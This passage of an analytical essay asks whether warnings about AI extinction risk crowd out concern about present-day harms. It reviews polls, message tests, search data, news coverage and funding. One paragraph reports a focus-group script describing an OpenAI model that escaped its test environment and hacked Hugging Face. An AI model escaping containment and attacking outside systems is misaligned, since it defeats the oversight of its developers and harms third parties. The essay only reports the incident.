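P(fear) × P(support | fear) = P(support) × P(fear | support)

so an arrow from fear to support fits the data exactly as well as an arrow from support to fear. Larger networks can rule out some directions, and Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out others in advance by assumption. For example, they let voting intention influence views about AI but not the reverse. That is reasonable, but it means that some of the arrows reflect the researchers' judgement.

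A third factor, such as distrust of technology, could also produce both the fear and the wish for regulation. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, half distrust technology. Of those who distrust it, 80% fear extinction from AI and 80% want bias audits. Both figures are 20% among those who trust it. Within each half, people are equally likely to want audits whether or not they fear extinction.

| People who want bias audits | Among those who fear extinction | Among those who don't |
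|---|---|---|
| Distrustful | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Trusting | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Everyone | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

In this population, distrust produces both fear of extinction and support for audits. A pollster who looked only at the bottom row would therefore find that people who fear extinction are more than twice as likely to want audits. But if everyone were made to fear extinction, support for audits would stay at 100 out of 200.

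General caution about technology is a good candidate for such a factor. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed a large sample of American adults and found that concern about AI was related to their trust in science and to whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. But worry can also cause caution. In the Georgia State experiment, the negative article made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications.

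The evidence on distrust of companies is less clear. Distrust fits the AIMS results, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation after controlling for perceived risk and other attitudes. This counts against distrust as a complete explanation but doesn't rule it out, because distrust might make people see AI as risky, and the perceived risk might make them want regulation. An analysis that holds perceived risk constant would hide that path.

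Fear of AI and support for regulating it don't always go together. Roniger notes that Republicans see more risk in AI than other Americans but support regulating it less. Dislike of government can evidently outweigh worry about the technology, and it might do so more easily when the proposed rule is a bias audit than when it is a ban on building superintelligence.

### From present-day harms to catastrophe

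Spillover could also run the other way, from everyday harms to catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test compares such appeals, argue that campaigners should mobilise people over everyday harms to build demand for wider measures. The experiments already described offer some evidence for this idea, since articles about ordinary risks and statements about job losses both raised support for government action. Negative messages about AI's environmental impact did the same in another experiment. But general support for regulation does not necessarily lead to specific measures, whether protections against catastrophe or bias audits.

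People seem more willing to act on present-day harms than on extinction risk. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence (2026)*, a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. On an index of how willing people were to act after reading about a harm, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in Battiston and colleagues' study, though the petitions and the ways of offering them differed.

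The founder argues that anger about a specific harm can produce broad rules. After the death of Molly Russell, a British girl whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful content, campaigners won an Online Safety Act that covers far more than the content she saw, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. This is a good example of a law expanding from one present-day harm to others, but it leaves open whether voters angry about chatbots harming children would go on to support limits on superintelligence.

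The research firm Engagious tried to make that connection. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

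The script that worked best began with current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then described an emerging problem, the recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Finally, it discussed catastrophe and the measures that might prevent it.

The middle step seems to have been important. In July the script had used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, which fairly convinced the liberals but not the conservatives. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Talk of catastrophe had sounded like scaremongering to them, but now it seemed plausible. Because the incident was a harm AI had already done, it gave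 participants a reason to believe in the larger danger without having to trust the people who sell the technology.

But focus groups can't show how much the story, or the order of the script, contributed. Between rounds, Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. It did not randomly assign people to hear different versions, and no group heard the same material with catastrophe first. A few dozen people in a room also influence one another, and their reactions don't show what share of voters would respond the same way. FrameWorks' focus groups appeared to show nearly the opposite, that people discuss present-day harms better once they stop thinking about a takeover. Both organisations were looking for a message that would serve their own cause.

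In the July study, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of voters generally, campaigners may not need to persuade them that AI could kill everyone before asking them to support a "kill switch" or government tests of AI systems.

The six measures also matter to people who care mainly about present-day harms, because only one of them, more say for citizens over data centres, directly addresses anything on the script's opening list. The other five were testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory reporting of incidents, the kill switch, stronger export controls on AI chips, and freedom for states to pass AI safety laws. A parent who came to Engagious worried about chatbots and left in favour of export controls would be an example of positive spillover from present-day harms to existential risk. But the parent's worry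 would have helped build support for a programme that does very little about chatbots.

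## How question format decides which risk comes first

Warnings about extinction can seem to reduce concern about present-day harms or leave it unchanged, depending on whether researchers ask people to rate the risks separately or choose between them. The wording also matters, especially whether a question mentions extinction or loss of control, and what time frame it covers.

### The same opinions, rated and ranked

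A hypothetical respondent rates her concern about biased AI at 8 out of 10 and her concern about extinction at 5. After reading a warning, she still rates bias at 8 but raises extinction to 9.

| Question format | Before the warning | After the warning | Apparent effect on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate bias from 0 to 10 | 8 | 8 | None |
| Rank the two risks | Bias first | Bias second | Distraction |
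| Divide 100 points between them | 62 for bias | 47 for bias | Distraction |

(The last row assumes that she divides the points in proportion to her ratings, so bias gets 8/13 of them before the warning and 8/17 after it.)

She is as worried about bias as she was before the warning. But if she could sign only one petition, she would now choose the one about extinction, when before she would have chosen the one about bias. Her rating measures how concerned she is about a risk, while her ranking is closer to a measure of how prominent it is in her mind. Her change of ranking doesn't hurt the victims of biased software if a legislature has time to pass a law on each problem, but they could lose their law if it has time for only one.

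A ranking can also hide a loss of concern. Suppose the warning had made her tired of the whole subject, so that her rating for bias fell from 8 to 6 and her rating for extinction from 5 to 4. Bias would still come first, so a researcher who had asked only for a ranking would find no distraction. Someone who rates both risks 10, the top of the scale, may have a firm view about which to tackle first but can't express it through ratings. Hoes and Gilardi base their published argument on three ratings, so they would miss a drop from first place to second.

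### A test that had to produce losers

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the communications agency Blue State ran a forced-choice test with 1,063 Americans. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

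Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This technique, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from rating every message highly. Each person saw each of the 18 messages an average of 3.3 times (15 × 4 ÷ 18).

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Social Change Lab's British trial supports this result, as extinction moved people to act far less than job losses did.

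The test did not consistently favor messages about present-day harms. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality and mental health as the least persuasive, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. The test shows that jobs and children are appealing subjects for a campaign, but none of its six themes was bias, so it is little help to someone campaigning against discriminatory hiring software.

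A single message could also lower a theme's average. One of the three mental health messages described AI as a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Respondents disliked it so much that, without it, the theme's average would have risen to zero, the point at which people choose a message as best and worst equally often. Three different messages about extinction might have scored better or worse than the ones tested.

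If a message gains a point each time someone picks it as most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as least compelling, each person adds 15 points and subtracts 15, so the scores sum to zero. Unless all 18 messages tied, some would have scored below zero even if people had found every one of them compelling.

The format also makes themes look like rivals. If each person's scores for *k* themes must add up to zero, and the scores for each theme vary equally from person to person, then the average correlation *r* between two themes has to satisfy

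k + k(k − 1)r = 0, so r = −1/(k − 1)

With six themes, *r* is −0.2. People who give jobs a higher score must, on average, give the other themes lower scores, even if worry about jobs has no effect on any other worry. With only two options, the arithmetic alone makes the correlation −1.

MaxDiff therefore measures how appealing a message is compared with its competitors. Measuring spillover would also require a group that had read nothing about extinction, but with 15 random sets of four messages, practically everyone in this test read about it. Trippenbach and colleagues don't claim that the test measured spillover.

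They are campaigners who want strong rules against catastrophic risk, so they have no obvious reason to make extinction seem unimportant. But they wrote the messages themselves, and before presenting the test in their article, they argue at length that extinction is a poor theme for a public campaign.

### Rating 16 worries at once

Ratings from the same month look very different. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, that asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job losses. Bias and discrimination came tenth, and superintelligence thirteenth.

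The level of concern matters more than the ranking. Every concern except the suffering of AI systems averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Superintelligence would probably have been among the less popular answers in a forced choice, but people here were fairly worried about it. Many neighbouring concerns had averages too close to separate with a sample of this size, so it matters little that bias ranked tenth rather than, say, twelfth.

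People who rated one of the 16 concerns highly tended to rate the others highly too, with an average correlation of 0.48. This may not mean that worries about AI reinforce each other, because some people give high ratings whatever the question, and that habit alone produces positive correlations, as does an anxious temperament. Ratings therefore tend to make concerns about different risks look mutually reinforcing, while forced choices like MaxDiff tend to make them look as if they compete.

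Experts' priorities also seem to change with the question format. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, covered 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when all the experts picked their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, but twentieth when experts rated severity. The format may not fully explain the difference, because experts rated severity only for risks they specialised in but could pick any risk as a top concern.

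### Likely, serious or worrying

People can consistently put extinction near the bottom of a list of risks ranked by likelihood and near the top of one ranked by impact. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked about 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to judge 18 risks (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Respondents rated each risk on two sliders, one for how likely it was and one for how much it would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as financial instability or loss of privacy, but higher in impact.

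A newspaper could truthfully report from these answers either that voters consider bias a bigger risk than extinction or that they consider it a smaller one. Multiplying likelihood by impact would not settle which is right, because the impact scale stops at "catastrophic". A respondent who rates a stock market crash as catastrophic cannot rate extinction any higher.

The bias question also listed examples, including hiring, credit scores, criminal sentencing and medical treatment, whereas the extinction question gave none. This could affect the comparison, because examples may make a danger easier to imagine. In Clearer Thinking's study, a random half of the participants read longer descriptions with examples, and their average concern was only 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that could have been due to chance. But those participants read examples for every concern,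 so the study doesn't show what happens when only one of two risks comes with examples.

A more serious problem is that the bias question hardly measures a present-day harm. Gruetzemacher and colleagues told respondents to think about "advanced AI", meaning systems much more capable than existing ones, and asked whether its biases would significantly increase discrimination and inequality within "the next decade or two". Someone who believes that hiring software already discriminates, and will continue to at the same rate, should give a low answer. The matching impact question was about social and income inequality, with no mention of bias.

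Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policy should balance efforts against all kinds of AI risk, which would make the dispute over near and distant risks pointless. Their conclusion is a reasonable response to what people say they fear, but it doesn't address the claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. People who think bias is more likely and extinction is worse may still lose interest in bias once they hear more about extinction.

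How worried people appear also depends on the question. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that "concerned" could reflect how likely people thought this was, how bad they thought it would be or how anxious they felt. Later that month it ran its own poll, asking how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all. Many people will evidently express concern about a danger when a pollster brings it up but seldom think about it otherwise.

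### Time limits, lists and open questions

The two polls of April 2023 also show how much a time limit affects the answers. YouGov's question had no time limit, and 44% said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods and estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The two polls offered slightly different answer options, but Rethink Priorities used the same options for both periods, and its figure for ten years was still less than half its figure for 50.

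Small changes to a question's verb can also matter. Roy Morgan, an Australian polling firm, found in October 2025 that 25% of Australians thought AI "presents a risk" of wiping out humanity within 20 years, up from 20% two years earlier. A person who puts the chance at 1% could agree that AI presents a risk but would not call extinction moderately likely. The rise since 2023 is more informative than the level because Roy Morgan can compare its own results over time.

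Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Only 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war. This is compatible with YouGov's finding that 44% thought extinction from AI was likely, because a person can consider several causes likely but pick only one as the most likely.

Open questions don't list options, but they still force a choice if they ask for one answer. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. They present this finding as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive.

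But just 4.5% of the answers were about bias. By the same reasoning, one could say that bias is a minority worry blown out of proportion by its campaigners. Deliberate misuse of AI by criminals and others came first, at 10.6%, and no worry dominated. The team also counted answers about "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Some of those researchers may have been thinking of a system that escapes human control, which would narrow or remove the gap between existential risk and bias. (The two figures can't simply be added, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories.)

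A 2023 survey asked AI researchers to put a probability on existential risk. Among the 1,321 who answered one version of the question, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that a question like this treats researchers as forecasters and imposes one idea of risk on them. That objection is fair when the answers are used to rank researchers' worries. But the question O'Donovan and colleagues asked would miss the extinction concern of a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction but worries more about misinformation because they see it every day.

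### Extinction, catastrophe and control

People forced to choose between AI risks don't always put large-scale risks last. For *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) surveyed 1,141 Australians in early 2024. When respondents chose priorities for government action, preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first, far ahead of reducing racial and gender bias. In a separate question about possible harms, they were most concerned about AI that was unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values.

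The results probably differ from the Seismic test partly because people were choosing between different things. A person may find a message about lost jobs more stirring than one about catastrophe and still think preventing catastrophe is the government's first duty. But the Australian wording was also very broad. "Dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" could include a failed power grid or a lethal error in a hospital, and an untrustworthy system could be one that rejects job applicants by race. A separate option that named human extinction was less popular, though at least a quarter of respondents chose it. About as many chose audits before release or liability for AI companies, both of which could help with present-day harms.

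"Control" has the same ambiguity. In Clearer Thinking's study, ceding more and more control to AI ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. The study defined ceding control as people losing their say over decisions and the future, and the longer description mentioned software that chooses advertisements and online videos. Travis M. defined superintelligence in a way that is closer to existential risk, as AI that surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation. People may worry more about loss of control partly because they can already see some of it on their phones.

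This matters for reading the large American polls of 2026. The AP-NORC poll of late September asked adults to rate the importance of goals for AI. About eight in ten rated human control of AI "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many gave those ratings to protecting workers, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The 2,140 respondents weren't rating everything highly, since only about half gave those ratings to technological innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China. Labow adds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high ratings to control and to workers, so the near-tie doesn't come from averaging two parties with opposite priorities.

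When voters must choose which worries them more, they lean towards AI disrupting the economy over AI "falling out of human control", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. This poll is not strictly comparable with AP-NORC's, because economic disruption is broader than harm to workers, and a person can consider human control essential without expecting to lose it. Still, a campaigner could use AP-NORC's figures to show that Americans want action on both risks, and the Foundation's to show that they care more about the economy.

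General questions about regulation can't show which AI risk concerns people more. In a national survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. People who want bias audits and people who want a ban on superintelligence would both answer "too little".

Even on that question, the answer options can affect how much dissatisfaction appears. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that when 933 Australians had to choose, 74% worried that their government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Annenberg's respondents could choose a middle option or say they were not sure, so they did not have to pick a side as the Australians did.

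### An audience that had already made up its mind

Polls and message tests compare opinions at one moment, but the organisers of a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 asked the audience the same questions before and after it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

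Of about 180 attendees, 89 gave answers to both surveys that could be matched. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably pushed both figures up. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

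People who attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Because 93% already agreed, the lecture could hardly have persuaded many more people on that question. Another 64 people answered only one of the surveys, and some of those who left early may have been the least persuaded.

There was no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a lecture on astronomy. Outside news is unlikely to explain a change over a single evening, so social pressure is the greater worry. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel they should report one, even anonymously. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. This pattern is consistent with newcomers learning something, but also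 with people with less settled views yielding to social pressure.

The lecture gave people a much stronger existential warning than five headlines did, but Soares and Kestin asked nothing about bias, fraud or jobs. Asking one question about these harms before and after the lecture would have given at least a hint of whether hearing about extinction for an hour makes people less interested in present-day harms.

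### A test that could find either answer

To measure spillover, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read either warnings of extinction or comparison texts. They could use the three sets of headlines proposed earlier, which separate the effect of adding extinction stories from the effect of replacing other stories with them. The main gap in the existing experiments is that researchers didn't ask participants the right questions afterwards.

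The outcomes should be support for specific accountability measures. A good one would be government testing of AI systems for bias before anyone uses them in hiring, housing and lending, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition, has polled people about. Others would be employers' liability for wrongful decisions and, for comparison, limits on the most powerful models. Support for such measures may already be high. In the coalition's poll, 75% favoured a proposal concerning decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and 53% favoured it strongly. Counting only strong support would leave more room to detect a rise.

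Respondents should then both rate these measures and choose between them, for example by saying which bill a legislature should pass if it has time for only one. A random half should rate first and the rest should choose first, because answering one type of question might influence answers to the other. If warned readers supported bias testing as strongly as everyone else but were less likely to choose it, they would resemble the invented respondent, whose concern stayed the same while her priorities changed. If their support for bias testing rose but their choices still moved towards limits on powerful models, the warning would have helped bias testing when a legislature had time for several bills and hurt it when there was time for only one.

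The researchers should ask again a month or two later, without repeating the warnings, because an effect that disappears within weeks is unlikely to influence a legislature. A delayed follow-up makes the study expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in strong support from 53% to 48% at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

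A study with three groups would need about 4,700 people in total at the follow-up. Battiston and colleagues questioned only about a quarter of their respondents a second time. At that rate, the study would have to start with nearly 19,000 people, compared with 10,800 in the three Zurich experiments combined.

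## Web searches, news coverage and funding

Critics also claim that warnings of extinction change what newspapers print and which organisations get money. Even an experiment on 19,000 people would show only how individuals react to what researchers give them to read, so the evidence for this claim has to come from records of what happened. Erich Grunewald examined some of these records in December 2023, in what he believed was the first attempt to check the claim against evidence. He says in his post that he works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about existential risk than to their critics.

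### Grunewald's model of search interest

Grunewald took Google search data from January 2022 onwards and looked at 14 topics. Four were issues, such as algorithmic bias and copyright, five were well-known critics of the AI industry, and five were organisations. He wanted to know whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in each of them. A simple correlation could not answer that, because after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 people searched more for almost everything to do with AI. His model therefore has three parts:

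1. General interest in AI (A) depends only on outside causes.
2. Interest in existential risk (X) depends on A and on other outside causes.
3. Interest in a particular topic (Y) depends on A, on X and on outside causes of its own.

In their simplest form, these assumptions amount to three equations, in which each *u* stands for the outside causes:

A = u₁

X = aA + u₂

Y = bX + cA + u₃

He wanted to estimate the effect *b*, which means comparing times when general interest in AI was the same but interest in existential risk differed. If people searched more for the Algorithmic Justice League when they were more interested in existential risk, *b* is positive.

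The table gives half of his results, in standard deviations. The last column compares the months between ChatGPT's launch and the extinction warnings of spring 2023 with the months after those warnings.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
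| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to +0.29 | +0.9 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

An effect of 0.3 is fairly weak: it would move a topic from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile. For ten of the 14 topics the interval includes zero, and the four clear effects are split evenly between positive and negative. Copyright has the most negative estimate, but Grunewald points out that most searches for it probably have little to do with AI.

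Both clearly positive effects are for a critic or a critics' organisation, and both clearly negative ones are for issues. One possible reason is that reporters writing about extinction asked Bender for a reply, and readers then looked her up. That would raise Bender's profile, but readers curious about who was arguing with Geoffrey Hinton would not necessarily become interested in wage theft. The estimates for the four issues average almost exactly zero.

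### What the model assumes

The estimates are right only if the outside causes are independent of one another. A television documentary about extinction and facial recognition would violate this assumption, because viewers would search for both afterwards.

It doesn't take much of this to produce a result like the one for the Algorithmic Justice League. Suppose that the true effect is zero, that general interest in AI explains 20% of the variance in searches about existential risk, and that a shared outside cause moves searches for both topics by half a standard deviation. The model would then give

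b = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.31

A shared cause that moved the two topics in opposite directions would produce an equally spurious negative effect.

Grunewald adjusts for general interest in AI, which boomed after ChatGPT, but searches measure that interest imperfectly. Any part of the boom he missed would have raised interest in existential risk and in the other topics together, making the estimates too favourable to positive spillover. The last column of the table is not adjusted for the boom. Interest in copyright rose more than interest in any other topic, even though in the model, interest in existential risk reduced it. Both could be true, since lawsuits by artists and publishers might have raised interest in copyright even more in a year without extinction warnings.

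As a check, Grunewald ran the model on five people known for their work on AI safety, who should have benefited from a wave of interest in existential risk. The effects were 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Max Tegmark, 0.1 each for Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and −0.1 for the researcher Paul Christiano. These are mostly in the expected direction, but Yudkowsky, who had called in *Time* magazine for AI development to be shut down, oddly gained less than Bender did. If the model shows such a small effect where there should be a large one, it could easily miss a moderate distraction effect elsewhere.

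Grunewald's post also came only about seven months after the extinction statement, so his data could show a sudden collapse of interest in bias but not a slow decline. He calls the evidence weak himself and relies on several kinds of it supporting the same conclusion.

### Followers and grants in 2023

Critics of the industry gained followers on Twitter (now X) at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump in followers around that time. This is some evidence that concern about extinction didn't draw attention away from them. But people seldom unfollow accounts, so a loss of attention would probably appear only as slower growth. Some of the new followers may also have come because of the dispute over extinction.

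Funding is a better test, because a grant to one organisation can't also go to another. Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on present-day harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The League's founder, Joy Buolamwini, published her warning about diverted resources two months after the 2023 grant.

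This doesn't prove her wrong. Foundations can take months to decide, so Ford may have chosen its August grants before the warnings began, and Grunewald didn't know when in 2023 MacArthur had made its awards. The recipients were also some of the best-known groups in the field, and a drop in funding would probably hurt lesser-known ones first. Grunewald concluded only that the worst and most immediate outcomes were implausible.

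Some groups were short of money, but the shortage was not new. In a June 2023 review, the European AI & Society Fund (2023), which then supported 30 organisations, described the field as under-resourced and said civil society groups wanted to do far more than the fund could pay for. The review came out within weeks of the extinction statement, too soon for the statement to have caused the shortage.

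### Which risks the news covers

Researchers have since counted which risks journalists write about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the negative effects of AI in each article and sort them by type. In the 16,312 articles that reported any, the shares were as follows. (An article could count towards several types.)

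| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| – of which privacy | 13.6% |
| – of which discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as images of child abuse | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk, in a period that includes the famous warnings of 2023. The count is rough, because GPT-4o put about 15% of a hand-checked sample into a plainly wrong category, and the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, partly because of paywalls. A passing mention of extinction also counts as much as a front-page feature about it. Even so, it is hard to argue that extinction had taken over the news. *Disappointment or hype?*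 (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, similarly found that they emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

Neither result rules out displacement. Allaham and colleagues pooled nearly three years of articles, so their figures can't show whether discrimination had a larger share of coverage before the warnings, or would have had one without them.

The same team used a different scheme to sort articles from six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), with much better accuracy. The share of articles labelled "discrimination and toxicity" ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel, and was 20.2% in the United States. But the label covered very different complaints. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false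 facial recognition match. Right-leaning outlets had the highest share of all, at 36.1%, and some of their articles complained that chatbots favoured leftists or that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. A reader of those articles might well conclude that AI is biased and still oppose an audit of hiring software.

The category closest to existential risk, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", has the same problem. About a fifth of American articles fell into it. Those from right-leaning outlets discussed the annihilation of humankind, while those from left-leaning outlets discussed ChatGPT's weak guardrails.

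The best source on changes over time is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database of harmful incidents that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles from news reports. According to the monitor, incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Coverage of extinction is only one possible reason for the falling share, because product launches, share prices and data centres have all received a lot of coverage since 2022.

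Present-day harms also compete with one another for coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), another OECD publication, divides the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained share while others have lost it. Time reported in early 2026 that incidents involving deepfake video had outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined since 2023. If coverage of wrongful arrests has fallen, attention to deepfakes is at least as plausible a reason as attention to superintelligence.

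A topic with a small share of attention may also have had a small share all along. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted words on OpenAI's website and found nearly 700 uses of "safe" and "safety" in the peak year, whereas "ethics" never got beyond single figures. "Ethics" was just as rare in the company's early years, before it wrote much about safety, so the gap in the peak year doesn't show that safety pushed ethics out.

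### Money for the two fields

In November 2023 a group of American foundations announced more than $200 million for efforts to reduce the harms of AI and promote its responsible use, according to the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*. They gave no timetable. Two years later, ten foundations promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, through a joint programme called Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

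Not all of Humanity AI's funding will go to accountability measures. The programme covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, and explicitly mentions automated decisions about credit and lending only under security. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the programme's first joint grants, in May 2026, included $500,000 each for DAIR, the AI Now Institute and a group that uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. In September, Humanity AI (2026) offered a further $10 million for community projects on education, work and the arts.

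Funding for work on catastrophic risk has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in that field. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One grant, of $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was larger than Humanity AI's average annual funding.

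The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, also lists the other funders. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another.

The gap is therefore wide and growing. If an average year of Humanity AI's funding represents spending on present-day harms, and Coefficient Giving's funding represents spending on AI safety, the share going to present-day harms falls from 22% in 2025 (100 ÷ 451) to about 9% in 2026 (100 ÷ 1,100), even though the amount stays the same. These percentages are only illustrative, because they leave out governments, universities and many smaller donors, and because "AI safety" includes some work on present-day harms. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience covers AI's effects on young people, and Jaan Tallinn,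 a major donor on existential risk, counts liability laws and labelling requirements among his priorities.

### Different donors

The two fields mostly draw on different donors, so faster growth in one is not clear evidence that it is displacing the other. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI include Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. AI safety money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's budget, and from Tallinn and a few others. None of the ten foundations appears in the bulletin's list of funders.

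Coefficient Giving's accounts also support Scott Alexander's guess that such donors would otherwise have spent the money on causes other than biased software. The organization funds work on pandemics, global health and farm animals, and those causes haven't obviously suffered either. In 2025 it increased its total giving by more than half, to over $1 billion, a rise of at least $330 million. AI safety accounted for $183 million of the rise, so giving to other causes grew too.

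The separation isn't complete. More than $200 million of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and some of them might also give to work on present-day harms. The OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin projects will spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, also gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits that October (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). But that money is meant to help charities, arts groups and local newspapers explore what AI can do for them, not to hold AI companies to account.

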